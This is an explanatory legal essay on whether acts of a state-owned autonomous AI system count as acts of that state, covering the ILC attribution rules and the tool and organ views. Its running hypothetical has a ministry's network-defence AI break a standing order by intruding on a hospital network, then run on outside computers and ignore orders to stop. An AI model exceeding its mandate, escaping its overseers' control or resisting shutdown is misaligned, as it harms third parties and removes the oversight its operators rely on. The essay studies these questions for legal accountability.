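# When an AI system owned by a state acts on its own: does it still count as part of that state?

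## What it means for an AI system to belong to a state

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that can choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Governments own such systems, and the officials in charge cannot always predict what they will do. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional military education, includes *Nationality of an autonomous system* (2021) in a list of research topics. The office sponsoring the topic asks, "What defines the nationality of an autonomous system?" It also asks how the answer affects the use of such systems in operations.

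A longer version of the entry, Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, shows the practical worry more clearly. In "mosaic" warfare, commanders would combine sensors, decision-makers and weapons from several allied countries and regroup them as the battle changes. Each ally has its own rules of engagement, the orders on when its military may use force. If one ally's sensor feeds a second ally's decision software, and the software cues a third ally's missile, somebody has to know whose rules bind the software. The longer entry also ties nationality to state responsibility, the rules on when a state must answer for a wrong done to another state.

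Nationality is a separate question from responsibility. The same entry summarizes a 2025 thesis on crewless ships by Lars Okmark, a US lieutenant commander, who found legal uncertainty about "vessel nationality, liability, and flag state jurisdiction". Those are three separate problems, so a ship's nationality could be clear while lawyers still argued about who pays for a collision.

### Property, nationality, attribution and immunity

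In law, a system can "belong to" a state in four ways. Property is the owner's right to use a thing, sell it and keep others away from it. Nationality is a lasting legal tie between a state and a person, company, ship or aircraft, which gives the state rights and duties over them. Attribution is the legal step of treating conduct as the act of a particular state. Immunity protects a foreign state, and some bodies close to it, from the courts of other countries. A warship belongs to its state in all four ways: the navy owns it, it flies the national flag, the crew's official acts are the state's acts, and foreign courts cannot seize it. An airline can easily belong to a state in some of these ways but not others.

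According to Air Freight News' *Pakistan airlines' jet seized in Malaysia for unpaid dues*, a Malaysian court ordered the seizure of a Boeing 777 in Kuala Lumpur at the request of a leasing company, which said Pakistan International Airlines owed it money. The airline said it had already paid. The Pakistani state owned the airline, which flew the jet on lease. An aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, whoever owns it, so a leased jet can have the nationality of one country and belong to a company in another.

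State ownership alone does not make a company part of the state either. Tajikistan owns all of Tajik Air, yet in *UAB Skyroad Leasing v. OJSC Tajik Air* a US court treated the two as separate, because the record showed no unusual degree of state control and no sign that separate treatment would lead to fraud or injustice. As a separate company, the airline could not be sued in a US court without a real connection to the United States. It had none, so the court dismissed the claim.

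A body can be distinct from a state and still share its immunity. Two Irish leasing companies asked an Australian court to wind up Garuda, Indonesia's airline. As Baker McKenzie's *Garuda airlines wins argument for foreign state immunity* recounts, both sides accepted that Garuda was a "separate entity" of the Indonesian state, but Garuda won immunity from the winding-up because Australia's immunity statute also protects such entities.

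A person's act can count as an act of a state even if the state neither owns that person nor claims them as a national. Suppose a government hires a foreign security firm to police its railway stations, and a statute lets the guards make arrests. International law treats a guard's arrest of a passenger as an act of the state, but not the same firm's work guarding a supermarket. Conversely, a tourist who breaks a shop window abroad is still a national of the home country, but breaking the window is not an act of that country.

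Conduct is also often attributable to a state that has no immunity for it. If a defence ministry orders uniforms and does not pay, the failure to pay is the state's own conduct. But under the United Nations convention on the immunity of states, which has not entered into force, a state cannot plead immunity over a commercial transaction, and a state agency counts as the state only while it is exercising sovereign authority. Immunity therefore depends heavily on the kind of act, whereas any conduct by a ministry is attributable to the state.

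An airline and a security guard are legal persons, whom a court can name in a judgment, whereas an AI system is currently a thing that legal persons own. No treaty gives a computer model a nationality the way treaties do for ships and aircraft. Of the four relations, only property applies to an AI system without dispute.

### How an abstract body acts

A state acts through people. Ministers sign its treaties, and guards close its borders. Scholars of international relations have long disputed what kind of thing this makes the state. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, distinguishes "flesh-and-blood" agents, meaning human beings, from "institutional" agents such as states and other formal organisations, and criticises much of the discipline for assuming that states are agents without defending the idea. Some theorists who rely on the idea concede that it should not be taken too seriously.

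International law needs only rules that determine whose conduct counts as the state's, so it can work without settling the dispute. Most of these rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted this text in August 2001. It is not a treaty, but according to *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), states and courts widely accept its rules on attribution, Articles 4 to 11, as customary law, which binds states without their signature. One United Nations count found 392 references to the Articles on State Responsibility in 163 cases between 2001 and early 2016.

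Under the basic test in Article 2, conduct must both be attributable to the state under international law and breach one of that state's international obligations. A soldier's salute to a flag is attributable to the state but breaches no obligation. If a private gang robs a foreign embassy, the harm is serious, but the robbery itself is not an act of the state. Neither condition mentions intention. Whether officials must have meant or foreseen the result depends on the particular obligation, which matters a good deal when a machine is the immediate cause of the harm.

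The International Law Commission explains in its commentary on the text that conduct includes omissions. In the embassy robbery, the host state is not responsible for the robbers' actions, but it may be responsible if police knew of the plan and did nothing. States owe one another due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states from their territory or from what they control. The conduct attributed to the state would then be the police's failure to act.

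Five of the rules on attribution matter most for an AI system:

- Article 4: the conduct of a state organ, meaning a person or body that forms part of the state's own machinery, is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank.
- Article 5: so is the conduct of an outside person or entity that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when it acts in that capacity.
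- Article 7: an organ or empowered entity that exceeds its authority or breaks its instructions still acts for the state, if it acts in its official capacity.
- Article 8: the conduct of a person or group is the state's if they in fact act on its instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11: conduct that none of the other rules covers becomes the state's if, and as far as, the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own.

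The drafters had human beings and their organisations in mind. Article 8 applies to "a person or group of persons", and Articles 5 and 7 use the slightly broader "person or entity". A computer program does not fit easily into either phrase. Chen and colleagues note that automated systems may run with little or no human intervention, which obscures the human agency that lawyers have traditionally relied on to hold a state responsible. One reply is that the program does not need to fit these categories, because the relevant conduct is that of the officials who set it running. Another is that the program is itself the "entity".

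Chen and colleagues separate legal attribution from looser uses of the word. It can also mean using forensic tools to work out where a cyber operation came from, or a government publicly naming whom it blames. The forensic work is better called tracing. It supplies evidence, but even a perfect trace to a ministry's computer does not settle whether the operation is legally attributable to the state. Nor does a public accusation by itself entitle the accuser to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps a state may use to respond to another state's wrong.

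### Autonomy and loss of control

Autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Later scales include the levels of driving automation. There are now several competing scales for AI agents, which are programs that take actions as well as produce text. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts these scales by whether they measure how well the agent performs tasks, the role it plays towards its user, or the role left to the user.

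*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A program that can recognise a hostile computer and shut it down could work at any of these levels with the same skill. If the user is an analyst acting as operator, the program suggests addresses to examine and the analyst does the planning. As a collaborator, the analyst shares the work with the program and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the program leads. The program contacts an approver only when it is stuck or reaches a step that needs permission, such as disabling a machine abroad. An observer can watch what the program does, and may learn from a log that it has disabled the machine.

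Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, roughly the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which grows with the tools a program can use. A program that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy but can do little harm, whereas one that has access to a whole network and asks before every step has low autonomy but could do great damage if the person approving its steps were careless.

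The design approach appeals to a state because it treats autonomy as something that officials chose and can answer for. But Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without its user. By that definition, a program that breaks away from its owner gains no autonomy, because nobody designed the break. Their scale measures how much freedom the owner meant to give the program, and a court might also want to know how far the program went beyond that.

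The other condition is loss of control, in which the owner can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. Definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts, describes it as a hypothetical scenario in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control can be expensive, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists among the possible causes a system's ability to evade oversight and to execute long-term plans. If thieves copy a ministry's system and run it themselves, the ministry has lost control of that copy, but the case would not meet the expert group's definition because the thieves still control it.

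A system can be highly autonomous, meaning that people rarely step in, and still be under control, meaning that they succeed when they try. For example, a system that works for a month without a single approval is under control as long as an order to stop would work. People can also lose control of a system with little autonomy, since one that must ask permission may stop asking because of a fault or an attack.

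### One system in three stages

A hypothetical case illustrates these distinctions. The defence ministry of State A owns an AI system that protects the ministry's networks. The ministry has a written mandate for the system and initially runs it on its own computers.

- Stage 1: acting within its mandate, and with nobody approving the act, the system disables a server in State B.
- Stage 2: against a standing order, the system intrudes on a hospital network in State B.
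- Stage 3: the system runs on computers that A does not control, and it ignores A's order to stop.

In Stage 1 the ministry made its system autonomous and the system acted as intended, so attribution looks easy. The harder argument may be about whether the act breached international law. States disagree about how far a cyber operation that does limited damage violates another state's sovereignty, and A might defend the act as a countermeasure if B had itself launched the attack that the system was trying to stop. B could not settle these questions by tracing the command to its source.

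Stage 2 removes the ministry's permission and keeps everything else the same. Chen and colleagues give a comparable human example, in which a military cyber officer uses official infrastructure to disable another state's power grid without authorisation, and the act is still the state's. Whether the same is true of the AI system depends on whether it can hold the same position as the officer. If the hospital sued A in B's courts, A might also plead immunity, but even a successful plea would not change A's responsibility towards B.

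In Stage 3, the system ignores orders and runs on somebody else's machines. Either change could occur without the other. Staff could unplug a system that ignored orders on the ministry's own machines, and a system on somebody else's machines might go on obeying. When both occur, A has no way to control the system. A could still be responsible for its own earlier conduct, for instance if officials neglected safeguards that would have contained the system. A might reply that events were beyond its control, but Article 23, the rule on force majeure, does not excuse a state that helped to cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. B would argue that A did so by switching the system on.

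The ministry owns the system in Stage 3 just as it did in Stage 1. If ownership settles whose act it was, then the act in Stage 3 is as much A's as the act in Stage 1.

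## The view that the system is a tool and its acts are those of the state that deployed it

Several international lawyers would agree that the act in Stage 3 is as much A's as the act in Stage 1. On their view a machine does not act in law, so the act that counts is a person's decision to use it. The people who make that decision in a ministry or an army are state organs, and under Article 4 their conduct is the state's. This reasoning does not depend on A owning the system, so they would give the same answer if the ministry had rented it from a foreign company.

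Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, applies this reasoning to the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armies. They remain organs of their states when they fight with the aid of AI, so their use of it is attributable to those states in the ordinary way. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility.

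Not everyone accepts the premise that a machine does not act. Paola Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024) reviews the dispute in criminal law. Gabriel Hallevy counts any movement of a machine as an act, even when a person is moving a robot's arm by remote control. The traditional theory counts only movement that a person wills, which excludes software however surprising its output. Gaeta sides with the traditional theory and points out that in practice the user stands trial. A US court convicted a Tesla driver whose car, running on Autopilot, killed two people near Los Angeles in 2019. This is fairly weak support, since the driver had a duty to supervise the car throughout. Cases in which nobody had a duty to supervise the system are harder.

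### Boutin's search for the human decision

Bérénice Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, also accepts the premise that only human beings act, but points out that if the Articles on State Responsibility deal only with human conduct, a state cannot be responsible for a harm that no human act or omission helped to cause. Boutin therefore looks for a causal link between a person's conduct and the breach. Where that link lies depends on the kind of system.

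Some systems work under an operator's direct control. Boutin's example is object-recognition software that assists a soldier who can also see the scene. The soldier's own conduct causes any harm that follows, and the soldier is a state organ.

Other systems act on their own within a mandate. An air-defence system in automatic mode identifies and fires at incoming threats within set limits. A human operator may be able to abort, but has little time and poor information about the situation, so Boutin gives the override hardly any weight. The relevant conduct is that of the officials who decided to deploy the system and set its limits.

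Attribution seems easier when an AI system assists human decisions, since a person makes the final choice. A targeting system may sift sensor data and propose targets, which an officer accepts or rejects. But the software works at a speed and scale that the officer cannot check, and people in that position tend to accept its recommendations, a habit known as automation bias. If approval has become a formality, Boutin looks to the officials who adopted the system, because they could have asked about its limits and risks beforehand. The officer and the officials are both organs of the state, so Article 4 applies in either case.

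This view is harder to apply to a future system with much greater autonomy, which people might come to regard as independent and perhaps sentient, and which could evolve and behave beyond human control. Boutin thinks the link to any human conduct could then be "too vague and weak" for attribution. The officials who set the air-defence system's limits decided, in outline, what it would shoot at. If a system instead changed its own aims after officials switched it on, their decision would explain why it was running but not much about why it took a particular action.

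Boutin suggests that lawyers could instead treat such a system as itself an agent under the state's direction or control, and attribute its conduct under Article 8. Article 7 might then cover cases in which the system broke its instructions. This approach is separate from the proposal to make the system an organ under Article 4. Boutin is unenthusiastic about the Article 8 approach because it implies that an AI system is an independent agent, which would support claims that such systems have moral agency or legal personality. Boutin prefers to keep human beings in the role the law already gives them, and concludes overall that state responsibility for military AI has no "responsibility gap".

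Treating an AI system as an Article 8 agent also raises a technical problem. Gaeta points out that Article 7 does not extend to those whose conduct is attributable only through Article 8. The system would therefore fall outside Article 7 when it disobeyed, which is when the state would be most eager to disown it.

### Gaeta's answer

Gaeta finds Boutin inconsistent. Boutin accepts the decision to deploy as a sufficient cause in the case of an air-defence system, and Gaeta sees no reason why it should stop being sufficient when the system is more capable. This criticism is not quite fair to Boutin. Gaeta's hard case is a weapon that can operate without any possibility of intervention by its operator, which is close to the air-defence example. Boutin had in mind a stranger case, a system that has developed beyond what its deployers decided.

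The more important objection is that Boutin asks for something the law does not require. The attribution rules derive from reports that Roberto Ago wrote for the International Law Commission. A state acts only through people, so a legal rule has to assign those people's acts to it. Ago called this a "normative" operation and held that it has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". The Commission adopted this approach, and its commentary distinguishes attribution from the mere recognition of a factual cause. If a border guard shoots a traveller, a court needs to establish only that the guard was performing a function of the state, not that the state caused the guard to fire.

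Gaeta applies this to what the US Department of Defense calls an "unintended engagement", in which an autonomous weapon strikes a target that its operator did not intend. If the conduct of the people who deployed the weapon is attributable to the state, it makes no difference that the machine acted autonomously in causing the breach. It also makes no difference to attribution that the officials did not know what the weapon would do. Their ignorance may matter a great deal if a prosecutor charges one of them with a war crime, because many war crimes require intent.

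The law of war also supports attribution to the state. Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Some commentators read this as covering even what soldiers do in a private capacity, which would go further than Article 7. Gaeta also defends attribution on practical grounds. Armies already disclose little about how they choose targets, and outsiders would find it even harder to establish a violation if a state could also plead that its software is a black box whose decisions nobody can explain. Gaeta calls doubts about attribution in this field "a dangerous intellectual exercise".

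Rohit Gupta makes the same criticism of Boutin in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), calling the reliance on causation a fundamental error. Gupta also writes that Boutin "absolves" the state when a fully autonomous system exceeds its mandate, but this claim overlooks the Article 8 proposal. Gupta agrees with Gaeta only in part. On Gupta's reading, every category in the Articles leads back to a human being, and Article 7 covers the excesses of the commander who approved the system but not those of the system itself. For a fully autonomous system that goes rogue, Gupta would rely on the state's separate duty of due diligence. Gupta thought in 2024 that such systems did not yet exist, and accepted that attributing their acts to a state might one day become questionable.

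Gaeta and Gupta seem to be right about causation on the text of the Articles, but it is less clear that this removes the difficulty. When a soldier shoots a civilian, the shooting is both the state's conduct and the breach of the law. When an official switches on an AI system, the state's conduct is switching it on, and the harm happens later and somewhere else, so something has to connect the two. In war, the concept of an attack largely provides that connection, because a commander who launches an attack has attacked whatever the weapon hits. The concept doesn't help when a ministry installs a network-defence program in peacetime, because the ministry has not launched an attack on anybody.

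Gaeta recognises that a particular rule may require proof that an act caused damage before a breach is established. A court could therefore accept that the deployment was A's act and still have to decide whether it caused the intrusion. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026), on the International Law Blog, suggests that the law may be moving towards standards based on effects and causation for partly autonomous cyber systems, because human intention explains their behaviour poorly.

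### Weapons that malfunction

Lawyers do not usually say that a defective shell acted on its own, and Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Application of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, treats autonomous weapons the same way. Albader imagines a government that deploys such a weapon to save lives, but the weapon begins attacking everyone, including civilians. The government could argue that the attacks are not attributable to it, but Albader thinks this argument is weak, because states are responsible for the malfunctions of their other weapons.

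The better defence, if there is one, is force majeure, which applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. It excuses conduct that is already the state's, so a state that pleads it has in effect stopped disputing attribution. Two of Albader's examples show how narrow the defence is. In 1906, French officers at firing practice on a warship killed an American on a passing American ship. The death was unintended, but France had been negligent and paid reparation. The International Law Commission accepts that force majeure might cover bombs that an aircraft in distress releases by accident, and Albader adds that the crew must have had no way of avoiding the distress. Albader concludes that states should not be able to use the defence for autonomous weapons, and Gaeta thinks its conditions would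 not easily be met.

This history includes software failures. Gaeta cites the American Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, which failed to track an incoming Scud missile on 25 February 1991 because of a software problem. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The case shows that a program can fail with fatal results without anyone treating it as an actor. It is not a precedent on state responsibility, because an enemy missile killed people on the battery's own side.

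The comparison with a malfunctioning weapon works best for a fault during an operation that somebody ordered. A shell that falls short has failed to do what its makers built it to do, and the failure is over in seconds. An AI system may have no such fault and still pursue its given objective by a route nobody thought of, in an operation nobody ordered. A lawyer can still call this a malfunction, but the word then means only that the officials did not want the result.

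### What states have said together

Most joint statements by governments come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so even cautious wording is adopted only if no member objects. A group of government experts has worked under the convention on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* covers the group's 2019 guiding principles, under which humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines.

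The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states that every internationally wrongful act of a state involving such weapons entails that state's responsibility. The Blueprint for Action, produced by a 2024 international summit on military AI and not limited to weapons, says in a passage quoted by Gupta that "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines". The expert group used nearly the same words in its December draft, *Rolling Text* (2025), and asked states to operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command.

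The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes its affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but criticises the weakening of the text by Russia, the United States and others. The final version omits references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only the law of war, where earlier drafts had covered all international law. These cuts matter for the tool view because, if Boutin is right that the decisive human choices are moving from operators to the people who develop and procure the systems, the report leaves out much of the conduct that would justify attribution. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to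 control and human judgment create no new legal standard.

In November 2026 the convention's review conference gave states two years to draw up an instrument on these weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. A month before the conference, 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the General Assembly.

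These statements fairly clearly rule out the defence that the machine is to blame and the matter ends there. But none of them is a rule of attribution. The 2022 sentence begins with "every internationally wrongful act of a state", so it applies only to acts that are already the state's. A government could endorse all of these statements and still argue that what its runaway system did was nobody's act, like damage from a storm.

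The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the sentence about machines, but told the expert group that responsibility is meaningful only if there is meaningful human control. The Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a ban would simplify attribution, because the breach would be the decision to use the weapon, and nobody would have to trace the later harm back to that decision.

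### An act that nobody could foresee

Suppose that A's ministry switches its system on in January. The system keeps learning from the traffic it processes, and in September it does something that none of its designers, testers or users had foreseen. Defenders of the tool view have two good replies to the objection that a decision in January cannot explain an act in September. First, the officials kept the system running every day in between, when they could have stopped it, and omissions count as conduct. Second, the officials did not need to foresee this particular act. They chose a system they knew to be unpredictable, so the state has little ground to plead surprise.

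The reply about daily decisions holds only while the officials can still stop the system. Once they cannot, only the decision in January and whatever they neglected before losing control remain. The reply about unpredictability, by contrast, has no obvious time limit. It would make A the author of anything the system did ten years later, even after strangers had retrained it. The law does not treat people this way. A state that trains and arms a soldier is not the author of a robbery the soldier commits five years after leaving the army, even if the training helped, because discharge ends the soldier's status as an organ. The Articles have no equivalent for a tool, because a tool never had a status to lose. Supporters of the tool view would need to say when a machine stops being in use. Gaeta does not need to, since that work is about attacks in war.

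Disabling the server in Stage 1 is A's act on every version of the view, even though no person approved it. The ministry deployed the system and wrote its mandate, just as officers set the limits of an air-defence system.

On the tool view, the hospital intrusion in Stage 2 is also A's act, and Article 7 is not needed because a tool cannot disobey. The standing order was a safeguard that failed, and the ministry is in the position of an army whose missile has veered off course. For Gaeta, it is enough that officials put the system to work in the course of their duties. Boutin would look for a cause and could probably find one in the decision to deploy a system that could reach hospital networks.

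In Stage 3, Gaeta's reasoning, applied literally, still attributes the system's conduct to A, because A's officials deployed it and its autonomy is irrelevant. On Boutin's reasoning, the link between that conduct and the officials' decision may be too weak. Article 8 does little to establish attribution either, because the system is ignoring A's orders on computers that A does not control. Boutin would still hold A responsible for developing or deploying the system without proper checks, if that breached an obligation of A's own. B would then have a claim about what A's officials did before the system escaped, and to recover for the later damage, B would have to prove that their conduct caused it.

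## The view that the system should be treated as a state organ

Boutin and Gaeta both start from the officials who deployed the system. Some lawyers have considered a more direct approach, which treats the system itself as an organ of the state, like a soldier or a tax inspector. Its conduct would then be the state's conduct, and nobody would have to look for the human decision behind it. The main attraction of this approach is that international law holds a state responsible for organs that disobey orders, such as soldiers, far more readily than for contractors who do.

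### Who counts as an organ

Under the second paragraph of Article 4, an organ "includes" any person or entity that has that status in the state's internal law, so a body that is an organ under A's law counts as one. A body without that status may still be an organ, because otherwise a government could avoid responsibility for its secret police by leaving them out of its statutes. In that case, lawyers look at what powers the body has in practice and how it relates to the rest of the government.

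The International Court of Justice has applied this reasoning to groups with no official status. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the Court accepted that such a group can be equivalent to a state organ if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state and is merely its instrument. Relevant factors include whether the state created the group, whether it gave more than training and money, and whether it actually exercised complete control. The test is hard to meet, and the Bosnian Serb forces did not meet it.

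A's network-defence system seems to meet some of these factors, since the ministry created it and it has never existed outside the ministry. But the Court was considering armed groups made up of people, and in Stage 3 the system does not meet the factor of complete control.

### Why a state cannot disown a disobedient organ

Under Article 7, conduct that exceeds an organ's authority ("ultra vires" conduct) still counts as the state's, even if other parts of the government disown it.

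The reason for this rule is largely the difficulty of proof. In 1898, during a dispute with Peru, Italy asked other governments for their opinion about it. Spain replied that any other rule would encourage abuse, since in most cases nobody could show whether an official had acted on orders. Paul Reuter, a French member of the International Law Commission, gave a more theoretical reason when the Commission debated the draft rule in the 1970s. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, he thought any other rule would amount to denying state responsibility altogether, because it would imply that a state can act only lawfully and that every unlawful act is somebody else's.

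The leading case is the Caire claim. In 1914 two Mexican officers tried to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a French national. When they failed, they took him to a barracks and later killed him. Nobody had ordered this, and it served no state purpose. In 1929 the French-Mexican Claims Commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted "under cover of their status as officers" and used means that their status gave them. The commission said it would have held Mexico responsible even if the officers' superiors had forbidden their actions.

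The rule does not cover private acts. In the Mallén case, which another commission decided in 1927, an American deputy constable with a grudge attacked the Mexican consul in El Paso twice. The commission treated the first attack as a private act. It held the United States responsible for the second because the constable showed a badge and took the consul to jail, although his motive was presumably the same both times.

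The seizure of Mukden is a larger example of the same rule. In 1931 Japan kept troops in Manchuria, in north-east China, to guard a railway it ran there. On the night of 18 September, officers of this force, the Kwantung Army, set off an explosion on the line near Mukden (now Shenyang) and blamed Chinese soldiers. The army then attacked the Chinese garrison and held the city by the next day. The cabinet in Tokyo had not ordered any of this, and on 19 September it decided to stop the fighting from spreading. Japan soon assured the League of Nations that its troops would withdraw to the railway zone, but the army kept advancing.

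The League of Nations held Japan to account, not a group of rogue officers. Its commission of inquiry under Lord Lytton concluded in 1932 that the Japanese operations at Mukden on the night of 18 September 1931 were not legitimate self-defence. No court ruled on attribution, and the Articles on State Responsibility came some seventy years later, but Article 7 would give the same result. Uniformed Japanese troops had taken a Chinese city, and if Tokyo could have disowned them, China would have had no state to complain to. Japan later recognised Manchukuo, the state its army had set up in Manchuria, so today one could also argue that it adopted the army's conduct under Article 11. That argument isn't needed, because the seizure was already Japan's act on the first night, before the cabinet had met to discuss it.

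A government that could not restrain its own army was still responsible for what the army did. So if someone can show that an AI system is an organ of State A, it would not matter that A did not know what the system was doing or had a standing order against it. An outright mutiny is a harder case, because the troops then reject the government's authority altogether.

### Pacholska's proposal

Pacholska holds that military AI raises no unique problems of state responsibility, which fits the tool view. But if a state ever fielded a "fully autonomous" weapon, Pacholska thinks it might be fairer to conceive of the weapon as an agent of the state and to treat it like an organ. Such a weapon would be a machine-learning system that can change its own rules of operation beyond a framework set in advance, and whose attack nobody can call off. None exist yet, and Pacholska acknowledges that many military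 experts regard them as fantasy.

In a hypothetical case, State Alpha is at war and has a base near the front line, on foreign territory. An automatic defence system guards the base. It looks for armed people who come within a set perimeter and show signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings or keeping off the roads. One evening an enemy group attacks a nearby village. The villagers flee towards the base through the fields in the dark, carrying machetes for protection. The system flags them as a possible target. The commander orders lights and audio warnings, but the villagers keep coming.

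In Variant I, the commander asks human sentries to look and authorises fire after they confirm that the group seems hostile. In Variant II, the system is fully autonomous and fires without confirmation.

On Variant I, Pacholska argues that if the commander took every feasible precaution, the attack was an honest and reasonable mistake, and finds it defensible to say that such a mistake does not violate the rule against attacking civilians. Some lawyers read the rule as purely objective, while Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken positions that make the attacker's intent or honest belief matter. If Pacholska is right, Alpha has committed no wrong and bears no responsibility. But this gap in responsibility comes from the law of war, and would exist even if the sentries had made the first mistake and no AI had been involved.

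In Variant II, Alpha could have asked the sentries, so it did not do everything feasible, and the attack was a breach. Pacholska attributes the attack to Alpha through the commander, who is a state organ and chose to use such a weapon. Alpha is therefore responsible without any need to treat the weapon as an agent.

The proposal is meant to spare the commander. If Alpha's responsibility depends on the commander having done wrong, Pacholska argues, the commander would have to face disciplinary or even criminal charges. This seems unfair if the weapon passed its legal review, was too complex for its users to understand, and malfunctioned in conditions like those of its tests.

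But a state's responsibility and an individual's guilt are separate matters, and a court can hold Alpha responsible without any tribunal punishing the commander. 

The proposal makes more difference if the commander is blameless. Suppose the tests had covered a night approach like this one and the sentries could not have seen anything in time. Then no one at the base failed to take a feasible precaution, so on the tool view it is hard to say what the breach was. If the weapon is itself like an organ, the breach is its attack on the villagers.

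Even then, Alpha could argue that if an honest and reasonable mistake by human soldiers is not a breach, the same should hold for a machine that it must treat like a soldier. It is unclear whether a machine can make an honest mistake. Pacholska leaves open how the rules on organs would have to change for agents that are not human.

The legal argument relies on the word "agent", which does not appear in the Articles but often appears in the Commission's commentary, usually in the phrase "organs or agents". In 1949 the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations as any person charged with carrying out one of its functions, "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska accepts that the Court had human beings in mind, but sees nothing in the definition that prevents its use for objects. Article 4 could then cover "organs or agents", including weapons. The proposal concerns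 only state responsibility and would not give the weapon legal personality or moral agency.

### Haataja and Lee

Samuli Haataja reaches a similar conclusion about software in a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, eds., 2021). Most of the chapter treats autonomous cyber systems as tools, but towards the end Haataja imagines a state giving a software agent some legal personality of its own, perhaps to distance itself from the agent's actions, as a government might privatise a state company.

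Haataja argues that a state could not avoid responsibility by making its software a separate legal person. The Articles on State Responsibility use "entity" broadly, and a body can be an organ whatever its status in domestic law. Software that depends completely on the state could therefore be an organ in fact. If it were not an organ but the law empowered it to defend government networks, Article 5 would apply.

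The weak point in Haataja's argument is its treatment of disobedience. Haataja holds that software cannot act against its instructions because it can only do what its programming allows, although it may do so in ways nobody foresaw. The example given is Mayhem, a program that defended its own server while attacking others in a competition, and whose developers were "often surprised" by its decisions about which flaws to patch. Kyyrönen's *Machines Making Decisions* (2015) had already concluded that autonomous systems cannot, by definition, exceed their authority in the legal sense.

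This argument treats a program's code and its orders as the same thing, which is reasonable for older software. But a modern AI system acquires its behaviour in training and then receives orders in ordinary language, so it can run exactly as its weights determine and still break a standing order, as A's system does in Stage 2. If anything, this supports the organ view, since Article 7 exists for agents that can disobey.

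Article 7 also requires the organ to act in its official capacity, and software has no uniform to show that it is doing so. Haataja suggests looking at the infrastructure and methods that the software uses, and perhaps at where a state has registered it. An attack from servers that investigators already associate with a ministry would look official. These signs are less useful for covert operations, which are designed to hide them. The legal scholar Kimberley Trapp has made the same point about secret agents, who look like private citizens when they carry out an attack.

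According to Gupta's essay on Verfassungsblog, Jaemin Lee argues from Article 4 that states may determine their own organs under internal law, so an autonomous AI system could be one if the state has delegated authority to it. But Lee considers the matter unsettled, because AI systems may eventually exceed human control so far that legal personhood is warranted. It would then be problematic to hold creators or owners responsible for actions they neither knew about nor controlled.

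Lee's doubt is a good objection to attribution based on ownership, but a weaker one to attribution based on status. Mexico was responsible for the attack on Caire because it had made the attackers officers, even though its government neither knew of the attack nor controlled it. If A had formally given its system a public function, A's position would be closer to Mexico's than to that of a mere owner.

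### The objection that organs are human

Gupta objects that every category in the Articles leads back to a human being, as one would expect from drafters who regarded autonomous AI as science fiction. On this reading, a state's freedom to name its organs does not extend to machines. Gupta also says that Pacholska and Haataja offer no legal basis for their proposals, arguing only that nothing prohibits the proposals and that they serve a useful function.

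The Commission's own commentary supports Gupta, since under it an act of the state "must involve some action or omission by a human being ...". The commentary uses "entity" for departments and commissions, which need not be legal persons, but people staff all of them. Pacholska does not really dispute this, and describes the proposal as entirely *de lege ferenda*, meaning about the law as it might become. Gupta is a little hard on both writers, since Pacholska relies on the Court's definition of an agent and Haataja on the wording of the Articles. But neither the definition nor the wording shows that a machine is an organ today.

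The Commission regards its rules on attribution as exhaustive unless a state has made a special commitment, so a state is not responsible for conduct that falls outside them. The absence of a rule against the proposal is therefore not enough for a claimant, who needs a rule that includes the machine.

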